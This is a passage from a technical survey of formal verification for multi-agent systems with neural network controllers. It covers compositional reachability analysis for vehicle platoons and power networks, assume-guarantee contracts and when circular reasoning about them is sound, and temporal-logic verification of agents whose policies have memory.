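The proof follows the same argument as the example. For any state in the input box, the first two terms are nonnegative, so the third can't be positive and the limit holds. The new box therefore contains every reachable state. The theorem also states that the result is the smallest set of its shape that does so, but the proof does not show this. That claim can't be true in general unless P = NP, because solvers handle semidefinite programs in polynomial time, whereas finding a ReLU network's exact maximum over a box is NP-hard.

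### A platoon and a power network

For the platoon, each vehicle's network had two layers of 15 units. Gates and colleagues started every vehicle with a gap error within 0.1 and a speed between 19.95 and 20.05, then lowered the reference speed for the lead vehicle by 2. Besides the five-step analysis of nine vehicles, they timed both methods on up to five vehicles:

| Vehicles | One agent at a time | Joint method | Ratio |
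|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 s | 4.01 s | 1 |
| 2 | 7.04 s | 75.39 s | 11 |
| 3 | 11.60 s | 562.94 s | 49 |
| 4 | 14.17 s | 3,636.62 s | 257 |
| 5 | 20.82 s | 41,025.05 s | 1,970 |

The split method's time grows roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles. For five vehicles, both methods solve 30 programs per step, one for each face, but the joint method's programs are larger. The matrix, which covers states, ReLUs and clipping units, has 39 rows for one vehicle and its neighbour and 176 for the joint problem. The number of ReLU pairs rises from 496 to 12,720.

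The short horizon makes the nine-vehicle result weaker than it sounds. A change at the front moves back by only one vehicle per step, so after five steps it has reached vehicle 5 but not vehicles 6 to 9. The model also holds each neighbour's state constant during a step, which keeps the coupling sparse but introduces an error that the proof doesn't cover.

The power network has four generation areas in a line, so the two middle areas have two neighbours each. The areas differ in their physics, but each has four state variables: the deviations in rotor angle, frequency, mechanical power and steam-valve position. Each area has one neural network per neighbour, with two hidden layers of 10 units, so a middle area's merged network has 40 hidden units. Gates and colleagues changed the load in every area at once and computed boxes for three one-second steps.

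The method also extends to physics that is only partly known. Suppose an agent's matrices $A_{ii}$ and $B_i$ can be any mixture of a few listed matrices. The semidefinite condition depends linearly on these matrices, so if one set of weights and one limit satisfy it for every listed combination, they satisfy it for every mixture. In the platoon test, each matrix could be scaled up or down by 1%, which gives four combinations. Even this small uncertainty widens the range of speeds from 0.1 to about 0.5 in a single step, because scaling a speed of 20 by 1% shifts it by 0.2 either way. The extension doesn't cover uncertainty in the coupling matrices $A_{ij}$.

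### What separate boxes lose

Gates and colleagues report that their method gives the same bounds as the joint method. They don't prove this, but it would be expected if both methods restart from boxes at every step. A bound on vehicle 3's speed depends on the states of vehicles 2 and 3 and on vehicle 3's network. The joint program also constrains the other vehicles, but a box contains no relation between vehicles, so those constraints don't restrict vehicles 2 and 3 any further. The one exception is that the joint program can pair a ReLU in vehicle 3 with a ReLU in vehicle 5, which might tighten the relaxation a little. If it leaves out such pairs, the two methods give identical bounds.

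A joint method that kept the relations between vehicles could give tighter bounds, as it did for the gap between the two agents on the line. In the platoon, the next gap depends on the difference between two speeds. Suppose two vehicles both have speeds between 19 and 20, but their speeds never differ by more than 0.1. The boxes allow a difference of up to 1, so over a step of 0.1 seconds they widen the gap's range by 0.1 on each side, when 0.01 would be enough.

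Reach-SDP can keep such relations because it works with ellipsoids and with polytopes whose face directions the user chooses, as well as with boxes. For their two-variable system, Hu and colleagues used eight faces, including four diagonal ones that each limit a sum or a difference. A platoon analysis could add a face for the difference in speed between two neighbouring vehicles. The program for that face would include only those two vehicles and the one ahead of them, so it would be about as large as the joint program for two vehicles. Some relations can therefore be kept without analysing the whole team at once.

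But even a joint method fails to verify some safe teams if its sets must be convex. If an agent can pass an obstacle on either side, any convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) demonstrated this in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, with one moving agent and one stationary agent. The forward sets overlapped the stationary agent, although no simulated run hit it. The platoon and the power network don't have this problem because nothing in them has to steer around anything else.

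### Splitting by pairs

Dong and colleagues instead split the team into pairs and work backward in relative coordinates. For each pair, they draw a polygon around every relative position from which the two policies could produce a collision at the next step. They compute each side of the polygon with a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation in which yes-or-no variables record whether each unstable ReLU is active. If the polygon lies inside the collision set, only agents that are already colliding can collide at the next step, so agents that start apart never collide.

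Each policy may take the states of all the agents as input, so each agent's behaviour can depend on every other agent. When checking one pair, the method assumes every other agent could be anywhere in the allowed region. A proof for the pair therefore holds wherever the others are in that region, but the method may fail to find a proof because of arrangements that never occur.

In their first test, Dong and colleagues trained two agents to imitate a standard collision-avoidance rule. The analysis took 11 seconds and did not prove the pair safe, because the polygon extended beyond the collision set. During operation, a check against the polygon can still show, in about 1.4 milliseconds, that the agents' current positions can't lead to a collision at the next step, allowing for measurement error.

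With ten agents and networks of two layers of 20 units, analysing one pair took 322 seconds, compared with 202 seconds for a team of two. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so analysing them all would take about four hours in sequence or about five minutes in parallel. Dong and colleagues had not trained these agents to avoid each other, and the analysis found unsafe regions. The test therefore measures computing time and isn't an example of ten agents proved safe. The agents' dynamics are linear, like the platoon's, and the analysis checks for collisions only at the time steps.

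### Nonlinear physics and denser coupling

*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) handles nonlinear dynamics by enclosing the reachable states in a box whose faces move continuously. The box gives each state variable an upper and a lower limit, and the method computes how fast each limit can move outward. Only states on the corresponding face affect an upper limit, so the method fixes that variable at its upper limit and bounds the effect of the others over their ranges. A system with $n$ variables becomes $2n$ equations, and solving them once gives boxes for the whole horizon.

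The largest test was a platoon of 50 vehicles with 200 state variables, analysed over 1.5 seconds of driving in 120 steps. A fast version of the method ran in 2.4 seconds and a more accurate one in 46. The tool POLAR took 4,256 seconds on a slightly simplified version of the problem, and JuliaReach failed with 20 vehicles. Only the lead vehicle had a neural network, with two layers of 100 units, while the other 49 followed a conventional control formula. The test shows that boxes can handle many coupled nonlinear agents, but not whether they can handle 50 neural policies.

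Splitting also saves less when each agent has many neighbours. Suppose each of five vehicles reacted to all the others, with a separate 30-unit network for each neighbour. One agent's program in the method of Gates and colleagues would then have a matrix of 138 rows, almost the size of the joint program for four vehicles in the original platoon, which took an hour. Splitting also doesn't help when a single agent has a large network. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), reachability based on network bounds is limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons, because the sets become too loose for larger ones.

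Gates and colleagues also assume that each agent's neighbours never change, which doesn't suit drones that move past one another. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, define an agent's neighbours as the nearest few within its sensing range, so the neighbours change as the agents move. They train functions that certify safety instead of computing reachable sets, and check a condition for each agent that involves only its current neighbourhood.

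Such local checks can still be too hard. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) includes a comparison on platoons, drone formations and small power grids in which effects arrive with a delay. When the method exploited only the structure of the team, every run exceeded the five-hour limit. The checks finished in every case only when the method also restricted them to reachable states. The time then stayed nearly constant as the number of agents grew.

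### Policies that are graph networks

In a *graph neural network*, the interaction graph is part of the policy. Each node, here an agent, holds a list of numbers. In each layer, it combines its neighbours' lists with its own and passes the result through a small network that all nodes share. After $K$ layers, a node's output depends only on nodes at most $K$ links away, so a verifier can analyse that part of the graph separately.

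Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) use this in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* to verify networks that predict voltages and power flows in electricity grids. The verification is step-wise because the networks don't control anything. It checks whether the predicted voltages stay within safe limits when the inputs contain small errors. The largest grid has 118 nodes, and for a three-layer network a typical neighbourhood contains 15 to 35 of them. By the paper's count of 160 ReLUs per node, this reduces the problem from 18,880 ReLUs to between 2,400 and 5,600.

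On this grid, a power-flow check took 1.3 seconds with input errors of 0.001% and 17 seconds with errors of 1%. The larger errors also reduced the share of outputs that the method verified as safe from 91.9% to 76.8%. With 1% errors, the check took 84 seconds for a related task in which the network must also find the cheapest way to run the generators.

These results may cover fewer errors than the stated specification, which allows the error at each node to vary independently. Tumlin and colleagues describe input sets in which a single factor controls the error in a given quantity at every node, so the errors rise and fall together across the grid. If their code works this way, the proofs don't cover cases where one node's reading is too high and another's is too low, which can happen in a team because its agents' sensor errors are normally independent.

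The same issue could affect their comparison with CORA, which encloses graph networks in polynomial zonotopes. On a task of predicting cascading failures, CORA was twelve times as fast, but their method verified 99 of 100 cases and CORA verified 86. Part of their method's lead in verified cases could come from a smaller input set.

*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024) introduced the polynomial-zonotope method and also allowed the links to be uncertain. The computing time is polynomial in the number of uncertain links, whereas checking every possible graph separately can require exponentially many runs. In a team, an uncertain link could represent a neighbour that may or may not be in range.

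In a closed loop, the neighbourhood would grow with every step. With three layers, an agent's state after five steps can depend on the initial states of agents up to 15 links away, which in many teams includes every agent. A verifier that restarts from boxes at each step needs to consider only agents within three links, but it loses the relations between the agents' states.

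## How do assume-guarantee contracts between agents work, and when is circular reasoning sound?

Gates and colleagues compute boxes for a platoon such that if a vehicle and the one ahead of it are in their current boxes, the vehicle will be in its own next box. An *assume-guarantee contract* states this kind of conditional guarantee explicitly, and engineers can write it before they analyse the team or even train the policies.

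### What a contract is

A contract for an agent is a pair $(A,G)$. The assumption $A$ is a condition on the other agents' behaviour, and the guarantee $G$ is what the agent must ensure if $A$ holds. For example, a drone might have to stay at least 2 metres from its neighbours as long as they fly no faster than 8 metres per second.

The standard definitions appear in Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks*. An agent *satisfies* its contract if every run that meets $A$ also meets $G$. Runs that violate $A$ don't count against it. A contract $(A',G')$ *refines* $(A,G)$ if it assumes no more and promises no less:

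$$A\Rightarrow A'\qquad\text{and}\qquad (A'\Rightarrow G')\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow G).$$

A contract that requires 3 metres of distance from neighbours flying at up to 10 metres per second refines the one above, so any drone that satisfies the stricter contract also satisfies the looser one. Engineers who retrain one drone's policy therefore need to re-check only that drone, as long as its contract stays the same or gets stricter.

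Two contracts *compose* into one for the pair:

$$\Big((A_1\wedge A_2)\vee(A_1\wedge\neg G_1)\vee(A_2\wedge\neg G_2),\;\;(A_1\Rightarrow G_1)\wedge(A_2\Rightarrow G_2)\Big).$$

The first part is the weakest condition that, together with both agents' promises, ensures that their assumptions hold. The second part joins the two promises. If this composed contract refines the team's contract, any two agents that satisfy their own contracts will together satisfy the team's. Incer and colleagues trace the idea to the pre- and postconditions that computer scientists use to prove programs correct. Bertrand Meyer introduced the word "contract" for it in his programming language Eiffel.

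### When each agent relies on the other

The lead vehicle's guarantee in a platoon doesn't depend on any other vehicle, so a proof can start there and work towards the rear. When two drones avoid each other, each drone's guarantee depends on the other's, so the proof has no such starting point.

Circular reasoning can be unsound. Suppose two agents copy each other in the same instant, so that $x_1=x_2$ and $x_2=x_1$. Each satisfies the contract that its value is at most 1 if the other's is. Both values may still equal 5, so the contracts don't guarantee that both are at most 1.

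The composition formula avoids this mistake. Let $P_i$ mean "$|x_i|\le1$". Agent 1 assumes $P_2$ and guarantees $P_1$, and agent 2 does the reverse. The formula then gives the assumption $P_1\vee P_2$ and the guarantee $P_1\Leftrightarrow P_2$. So if at least one value is in $[-1,1]$, both are, but it doesn't follow from the contracts that either one is.

Time can supply the missing starting point. Let $G_i(k)$ be the set of states that agent $i$ promises to be in at step $k$, and $A_i(k)$ the set in which it assumes the other agent, $j$, to be. The circular rule has three conditions:

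1. Each agent starts within its promise: $x_i(0)\in G_i(0)$.
2. If agent $j$ is in $A_i$ at every step up to $k$, then agent $i$ is in $G_i$ at every step up to $k+1$.
3. Each promise covers what the other agent assumes: $G_j(k)\subseteq A_i(k)$ for every $k$.

Both guarantees then hold at every step. By condition 1, they hold at step 0. Suppose they hold up to step $k$. By condition 3, both assumptions hold up to step $k$, so by condition 2 both guarantees hold up to step $k+1$. The same proof works for any number of agents if condition 3 applies to all of each agent's neighbours.

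For a case where the rule works, let each agent follow

$$x_i^+=0.5\,x_i+g\,p(x_j),\qquad |p(s)|\le|s|,\quad g\ge 0,$$

where $p$ could be a neural network. Both agents start within $[-1,1]$, and each promises to stay there at the next step if the other has stayed there so far. As long as both are within 1,

$$|x_i^+|\le 0.5\,|x_i|+g\,|x_j|\le 0.5+g ,$$

so the contract holds whenever $g\le0.5$. No larger value works for every such $p$. With $p(s)=s$, $g=0.6$ and both agents starting at 1, each moves to 1.1 and then grows by 10% per step.

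The copying agents fail condition 2 because an assumption about step $k$ lets them guarantee step $k$ but not step $k+1$. Even if both start at 0, both may jump to 5 at the next step. A one-step delay fixes this. If each agent copies the other's *previous* value and both start within 1, they stay within 1.

The closed-loop model includes this delay because the next states depend on the current ones. The delay disappears if two policies exchange their intended actions by radio and each responds to the other's within the same step. Circular contracts also define the run-time shields in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where each agent assumes that all the others meet their obligations.

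### Continuous time has no next step

Real drones move continuously, so condition 2 needs a replacement. Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems*, use two notions of satisfaction:

- *Weak satisfaction*: for every time $t$, if the assumption holds throughout $[0,t]$, the guarantee holds throughout $[0,t]$.
- *Uniform strong satisfaction*: there is one $\delta>0$ such that for every $t$, if the assumption holds throughout $[0,t]$, the guarantee holds throughout $[0,t+\delta]$.

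They prove that weak satisfaction is enough if the physical influences between groups of agents contain no cycle. If there is a cycle, they require strong satisfaction and run the induction over intervals of length $\delta$.

An example shows how weak satisfaction fails in a cycle. Let $\dot x_1=\sqrt{|x_2|}$ and $\dot x_2=\sqrt{|x_1|}$, with both agents starting at 0. Each agent's contract requires it to stay at 0 as long as the other does, and each weakly satisfies its contract. But $x_1=x_2=t^2/4$ also solves both equations, so both agents can leave 0 together. This happens because the square root has infinite slope at zero. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) cites a published counterexample whose dynamics also have unbounded slope near some point. A ReLU network's slope is bounded, so a ReLU policy can't introduce this problem.

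The value of $\delta$ must also be the same at all times. If it could shrink, the induction might advance by half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, and never get past one second. If the promised set includes its boundary, a continuous trajectory is still inside the set at one second, and the induction can restart from there. Liu and colleagues use sets without their boundaries, so the trajectory could be on the boundary at one second, and therefore outside the promised set.

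An engineer can get strong satisfaction from weak satisfaction by adding a margin. Suppose an agent weakly satisfies its contract even when its neighbours stray up to a distance $\varepsilon$ outside the assumed set. If the neighbours' speeds have a common limit, they need some time $\delta$ to stray that far, and the agent's guarantee holds for that extra time.

The same distinction applies to systems that mix continuous motion with jumps, such as a drone whose policy picks a new action ten times a second. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) shows that for these systems, weak satisfaction is enough for one-way chains but generally not for feedback.

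Liu and colleagues applied their theorem to a ring of 1,000 heated rooms and to five mobile robots. In both systems, the influences between agents form cycles. The controllers are formulas rather than neural networks, and each takes about 0.1 milliseconds or less to evaluate. The control effort grows without limit as an agent approaches the edge of its promised region, which keeps the agent inside. The proof therefore requires actuators without limits and at least as many control inputs as state variables. Real heaters and motors meet the first requirement only approximately.

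### Checking a contract by linear programming

When the dynamics and the contract are both linear, a computer can quickly check whether the contract is satisfied. In the example above with $p(s)=s$, the largest possible next state is the maximum of $0.5x+gs$ subject to $-1\le x\le1$ and $-1\le s\le1$. This is a linear program whose maximum is $0.5+g$, so the contract holds if $0.5+g\le1$.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) combines such programs with induction over time. Each linear inequality in its contracts may involve two consecutive steps, so an assumption can limit how far a neighbour moves per step as well as where it may be. A guarantee may involve both the agent's input and its output. This lets a following vehicle's contract guarantee a gap to the vehicle ahead, which two separate position ranges can't express.

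Sharf and colleagues used their tools to prove a safety specification for two automated vehicles. Their composition rule covers only one-way chains, so it doesn't apply to two vehicles that react to each other. A later paper, *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021), also uses linear programs to check whether the components' contracts together refine the system's contract.

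### Finding the contract

Checking a given contract is easier than choosing one. Each agent's promises must be strong enough for the other agents to rely on, yet weak enough for that agent to keep.

A variation on the example shows what makes this possible. Let the coupling differ between the two agents:

$$x_1^+=0.5x_1+a\,p_1(x_2),\qquad x_2^+=0.5x_2+b\,p_2(x_1),\qquad a,b>0.$$

Agent $i$ promises $|x_i|\le r_i$, and we may choose both limits. The promises hold if $a\,r_2\le0.5\,r_1$ and $b\,r_1\le0.5\,r_2$. Multiplying the two inequalities gives $ab\le0.25$, and whenever $ab\le0.25$, choosing $r_1=2a\,r_2$ satisfies both. This is a *small-gain condition*, which means that a disturbance that travels once around the loop must not return larger. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, equal limits fail, but $r_1=2$ and $r_2=1$ work.

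With many agents and many state variables, a computer has to search for the limits. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) present a method for doing this in coupled linear systems in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. Each subsystem treats its neighbours' influence as a disturbance and guarantees that its state and control input will stay in zonotopes whose generators have fixed directions but adjustable lengths. For a given choice of lengths, the method solves a linear program for each subsystem to look for a controller and measure how far the resulting states and inputs extend beyond the guaranteed zonotopes. The contracts are compatible when these excesses sum to zero.

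This sum is a convex function of the lengths, so a simple downhill search can't get stuck at a poor local solution. Each subsystem's program also supplies its share of the search direction, so nobody has to solve one large problem. Ghasemi and colleagues compared the search with a single joint program for the same kind of local controllers:

| State variables | Coupling strength | Joint program | Contract search |
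|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 6.75 s | 0.02 s |
| 100 | 0.1 | 961 s | 3.6 s |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | timed out | 27 s |
| 20,000 | 0.00001 | timed out | 217 s |

The times exclude setting up the programs. The coupling column matters more, because Ghasemi and colleagues weakened the coupling as the network grew so that a solution would always exist. They placed the subsystems at random in a square of fixed size, so larger networks are denser. By a rough estimate that ignores the square's edges, each subsystem in the largest test has about 300 neighbours. Even so, their combined influence is about fifty times weaker than in the test with 100 state variables. The search can therefore handle thousands of weakly coupled subsystems, but it was not tested on thousands of strongly coupled ones.

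This search also designs the controllers, which isn't possible when the policies are already trained. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) adjusts only the contracts, guided by a measure of how much disturbance each subsystem can tolerate. It handles nonlinear systems over finite horizons. The resulting contracts are maximal for two subsystems, but the paper does not extend that result to more.

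Another approach is to learn the assumption from failed proofs. An algorithm proposes an assumption and checks whether the agent meets its guarantee under it. If not, the algorithm strengthens the assumption. It then checks whether the rest of the system satisfies the assumption, and weakens it if a failure of this check turns out to be harmless. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, report that researchers first developed such learning for finite-state systems and later extended it to probabilistic and hybrid ones. Ghasemi and colleagues describe a simpler method for monotone systems, such as some traffic models, in which larger inputs never lead to smaller states. It uses a binary search to find how much influence a subsystem can tolerate.

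The *quotient* of two contracts is the least demanding contract for a missing component that still meets the overall goal. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, automate its calculation for a class of temporal-logic formulas. In their emergency-braking example, the speed one second ahead must not exceed the obstacle's distance minus one metre. The vehicle follows speed commands to within 0.5 metres per second, so it is enough for the missing supervisor to command at most the distance minus 1.5. If a neural network filled that role, this inequality would be the property to verify.

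### When the component is a neural network

With a neural policy, condition 2 of the circular rule becomes a question for a network verifier. For every allowed disturbance $w_i$, it must prove that

$$x_i\in G_i(k),\;\; x_j\in A_i(k)\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; f_i\big(x_i,x_j,\pi_i(x_i,x_j),w_i\big)\in G_i(k+1).$$

This query covers one agent, one network and one step. If the contract is the same at every step, one query per agent is enough. Relaxation error doesn't build up over time as it does in a forward computation, because each query starts from the promised set rather than the previous step's over-approximation. But the promise has to be loose enough to allow for one step's error. In the first example, if the true bound is $|p(s)|\le1$ on $[-1,1]$ but the verifier can only prove $|p(s)|\le1.2$, the contract is provable only for $g$ up to about 0.42 instead of 0.5.

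Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed contracts for neural components in 2018. They considered a car in which a network classifies traffic lights, and split the property "the car stops within three seconds of a red light" into two requirements. The braking system and vehicle must stop in time whenever the network outputs "red", and the network must output "red" for images of red lights. To check the second requirement, they grouped the training inputs into clusters with the same correct label. A verifier had to prove that the network gives that label to every input within a certain distance of a cluster's centre.

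Păsăreanu and colleagues tested this step on ACAS Xu, starting from about 2.7 million inputs. The verifier proved 125 regions safe against every wrong advisory and another 52 safe against particular ones. Each proof covers a single step and only part of the input space. For any other input, they proposed run-time guards that switch to a fail-safe action. The proofs don't rule out near-collisions over a whole encounter, such as those Bak and Tran later found.

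The later methods of Gates, Dong, Zhou and their colleagues analyse closed loops, checking one agent, pair or neighbourhood at a time. These partial proofs must also fit together at the interfaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that contracts are not enough if components exchange data without preserving its meaning. Suppose one drone sends the position it measured a moment ago and another reads it as the current position. Both may satisfy their contracts as written, even though the first drone's guarantee doesn't match the second's assumption. Incer and colleagues built a related example, a pendulum controlled by two programs running on separate clocks. The system worked when the programs respected the timing limits derived from the contracts and failed when they violated them.

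### Contracts as training targets

Contracts can also guide training. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, divide a team's task into events, such as pressing a particular button. A contract lists one or more events, with a time limit $t$ and a required success probability $p$ for each. It also includes a rule for choosing the next event and a small automaton that tracks the team's progress. An agent satisfies the contract if it completes each event within $t$ with probability at least $p$, even from the worst state in which the event may begin.

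The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, an optimiser assigns events to agents and sets the probabilities so that the team would meet its target with as little extra training as possible. Then the agents furthest below their requirements train, and the algorithm measures their success again. The agents learn with tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for each state and action in a table and uses no neural network.

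In one maze, a king, a knight and a rook move like chess pieces and press plates to open gates for the king. After 0.94 million training steps, the king succeeded at its first plate in 1% of test episodes, and the optimiser switched the team to another route. By 2.75 million steps, the estimated success rates for the six events on that route were between 0.98 and 1. If these were true worst-case probabilities, their product would guarantee a team success rate of at least 0.96.

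On three other benchmarks, with two or three agents and five training seeds each, Klukas and Neary observed 100% success at the end of training. In short timing trials, the baseline methods took about 7 to 11 times as long. But the baselines trained neural networks, so the contracts alone may not explain the difference.

Klukas and Neary prove that components satisfying their contracts still satisfy them when combined. They don't prove that the trained agents satisfy the contracts, and they describe the success rates as "not certified" estimates. Each estimate comes from 128 episodes with randomly sampled starting states, whereas the contract concerns the worst one. They ran 50 final tests of the whole team per seed, and even 50 successes would only support a failure rate below about 6% with 95% confidence.

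The composition proof also avoids circular reasoning, because only one event is active at a time and the agents not involved in it follow an idle policy that is assumed not to interfere. This scheme doesn't cover drones that must avoid each other while all of them are moving. Klukas and Neary leave simultaneous contracts to future work.

### Are provable contracts too loose to use?

Guarantees that are easy to prove tend to be loose, meaning they allow behaviour that the agent never produces. The other agents must then be verified against that behaviour too, so the proof may fail even though the team is safe.

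The two-agent example shows that this can happen even with exact bounds. When $a=1$, $b=0.3$, $p_1(s)=s$ and $p_2(s)=-s$, agent 2 pushes back against agent 1, and both states shrink towards zero from any start. But $ab=0.3$ exceeds 0.25, so no pair of fixed limits works. The contracts record only the maximum size of each influence and omit its direction, even though the team is stable because of that direction.

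One remedy is to let the promises change over time. In this example, limits that grow by about 5% per step satisfy the circular rule. After 20 steps they are about 2.5 times their initial width, which may be acceptable for a short manoeuvre but not for a long flight.

A more effective remedy is to give closely linked agents a joint contract. For this pair, a short calculation gives

$$0.3\,(x_1^+)^2+(x_2^+)^2=0.55\,\big(0.3\,x_1^2+x_2^2\big),$$

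so the two agents together can promise to stay inside an ellipse, and the ellipse shrinks at every step. Liu and colleagues group agents in a similar way. Agents whose tasks depend on one another form a cluster, and their guarantees can concern the distances between them. The cost is that each cluster needs a joint analysis, which gets harder as the cluster grows.

Designers can also train the policy to meet the contract. Chaudhury and colleagues' training method penalises large computed reachable sets, and their results suggest that a policy can become easier to verify without driving very differently. A conservative contract then reduces performance somewhat, for example by requiring wider spacing between drones, but doesn't prevent the proof.

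These replies work best when agents are far apart or form small groups, and when someone can still change the policies. The objection is stronger for dense teams whose policies are already trained. The large-scale results don't refute it in that case, because Ghasemi and colleagues had to weaken the coupling to reach 20,000 state variables, and the controllers for the 1,000 rooms were formulas designed to satisfy their contracts.

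## Can guarantees cover unlimited time and policies with memory?

Some contracts guarantee behavior for unlimited time, for example that two coupled agents stay within $[-1,1]$. Reachable sets, however, are usually computed up to a finite time horizon, and mostly for policies that react only to current inputs. A *recurrent* network also has a memory, a list of numbers called its *hidden state*, which it updates at every step and uses at the next.

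### Two properties in temporal logic

Engineers can state requirements on whole runs in *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced for computer programs in 1977. The formula $\Box\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step, and $\Diamond\varphi$ means that it holds now or at some later step. "Never collide" and "eventually reach the landmark and stay there" become

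$$\Box\,\big(\lVert p^1-p^2\rVert\ge d\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Diamond\Box\,(\text{near the landmark}).$$

The order of the operators matters, because $\Box\Diamond$ would only require the drone to keep returning to the landmark. A bound, as in $\Box^{\le k}$, limits the operator to the next $k$ steps.

"Never collide" and "eventually reach the landmark" need different kinds of proof. A run violates the first at a definite step, but no finite part of a run can establish a violation of the second, because the landmark might still be reached later.

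### From two aircraft to agents with memory

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues extended exact verification to several agents whose networks have no memory in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020). Their test had two aircraft, each with its own copy of VerticalCAS, which gives climb and descent advice once a second. Each copy has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has seven layers of 45 units. Each pilot could choose between two accelerations, which gives up to four outcomes per second and up to 1,024 sequences over five seconds. They checked whether one pilot could ensure that the aircraft would be more than 100 feet apart in height after $k$ seconds, whatever the other pilot did.

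In each test, the starting height varied by only four feet and everything else was fixed. When the whole problem was encoded as one program, the tests for two of the four ranges of starting heights finished in less than ten seconds for $k=5$. The other two took between 5 and 17 minutes for $k=3$ and exceeded the one-hour limit for $k=4$.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extended this work to recurrent policies, all LTL formulas and unlimited time. The policy of agent $i$ now computes

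$$(a_i,\,h_i^+)=r_i(o_i,\,h_i),$$

where $o_i$ is its observation, $a_i$ its action and $h_i$ its hidden state. The joint state has to include every agent's hidden state, because two teams in identical positions may act differently if their histories differ.

### How the encoding works

The method turns each ReLU into linear constraints with one yes-or-no variable. For a ReLU with output $y$ and input $z\in[l,u]$, where $l<0<u$, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, use

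$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,\delta,\qquad y\le z-l\,(1-\delta),\qquad \delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $\delta=1$, the second and fourth constraints force $y=z$. If $\delta=0$, the first and third force $y=0$. If $\delta$ could take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints would describe exactly the triangle that looser methods use. The binary variables make the encoding exact but also hard to solve.

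The physics must be piecewise linear too. Hosseini and colleagues approximate trigonometric functions with piecewise linear ones, so their proofs hold for the approximated physics. They then unroll the loop and use a solver to search for a run that violates the formula. The solver either returns such a run as a counterexample or proves the property by showing that none exists.

Before they call the solver, they try a quicker method that propagates upper and lower bounds through time. Their small example shows why this often fails for a network with memory. The network receives new inputs $x_1,x_2\in[0,1]$ at each step and updates its memory $m$, which starts at 0:

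$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad m^+=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1-y_2+m).$$

The memory never leaves 0, because $y_2$ is never smaller than $y_1$. The separate bounds $y_1\in[0,1]$ and $y_2\in[0,2]$ omit this relation, so they allow $y_1=1$ with $y_2=0$, which never occur together. As a result, the upper bound on the memory rises by 1 per step and reaches 3 after three steps. The mixed-integer program keeps the relation and so finds the true value.

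The bounds still help the solver. Since $x_1+x_2$ is never negative, the second ReLU is always active, and the program can replace it with its input. Over three steps, this removes three of the nine ReLUs and cuts the possible activation patterns from 512 to 64. Hosseini and colleagues call this *adaptive splitting*.

### Why a time limit makes the question decidable

A bounded formula involves finitely many steps, so it has finitely many yes-or-no variables. Solving one linear program for each combination of their values may take very long, but it always ends with an answer.

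When time is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent ever reaches a given region. Akintunde and colleagues prove this for a single agent without memory by making the loop between agent and environment imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Four numbers describe the machine: its internal state, the symbol under its reading head, and two decimals whose digits are the symbols to the left and right of the head. To move the head, the loop removes the first digit of one decimal and adds a digit to the front of the other. Deciding whether the agent ever reaches the region would then mean deciding whether a program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

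Hosseini and colleagues object that removing a digit requires rounding down, which is discontinuous, whereas ReLU networks are continuous. They are right about rounding arbitrary numbers, but the proof appears to survive because the tape uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2. After multiplication by ten, the decimal therefore lies between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23, and a continuous function can round it down by staying flat on each of these ranges and rising in the gaps. Hosseini and colleagues rely instead on the known result that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. According to *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016), reachability over unlimited time is already undecidable for piecewise-linear systems with two state variables.

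Many individual cases are still solvable. A verifier for unlimited time simply needs a third possible answer, "unknown".

### Lassos and invariants

Unrolling for $k$ steps can disprove "never collide" by finding a collision. It can also prove "eventually reach the landmark" if every run gets there within $k$ steps. Proving "never collide" or disproving "eventually reach the landmark" requires an argument about infinitely many steps.

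A *lasso* is a run that returns to an earlier joint state, after which the agents and the environment can repeat the same loop forever. If the run has not met the goal by the time the loop closes, it may never do so. One such lasso is enough to disprove the claim that the agents will eventually meet the goal. A lasso can't prove that the agents never collide, because that claim covers all runs.

The team must return to exactly the same state, including every number in every agent's memory, and some runs that miss the goal never do. For example, an agent that starts at position 1 and halves its distance to 0 at each step never reaches 0 and never visits the same position twice.

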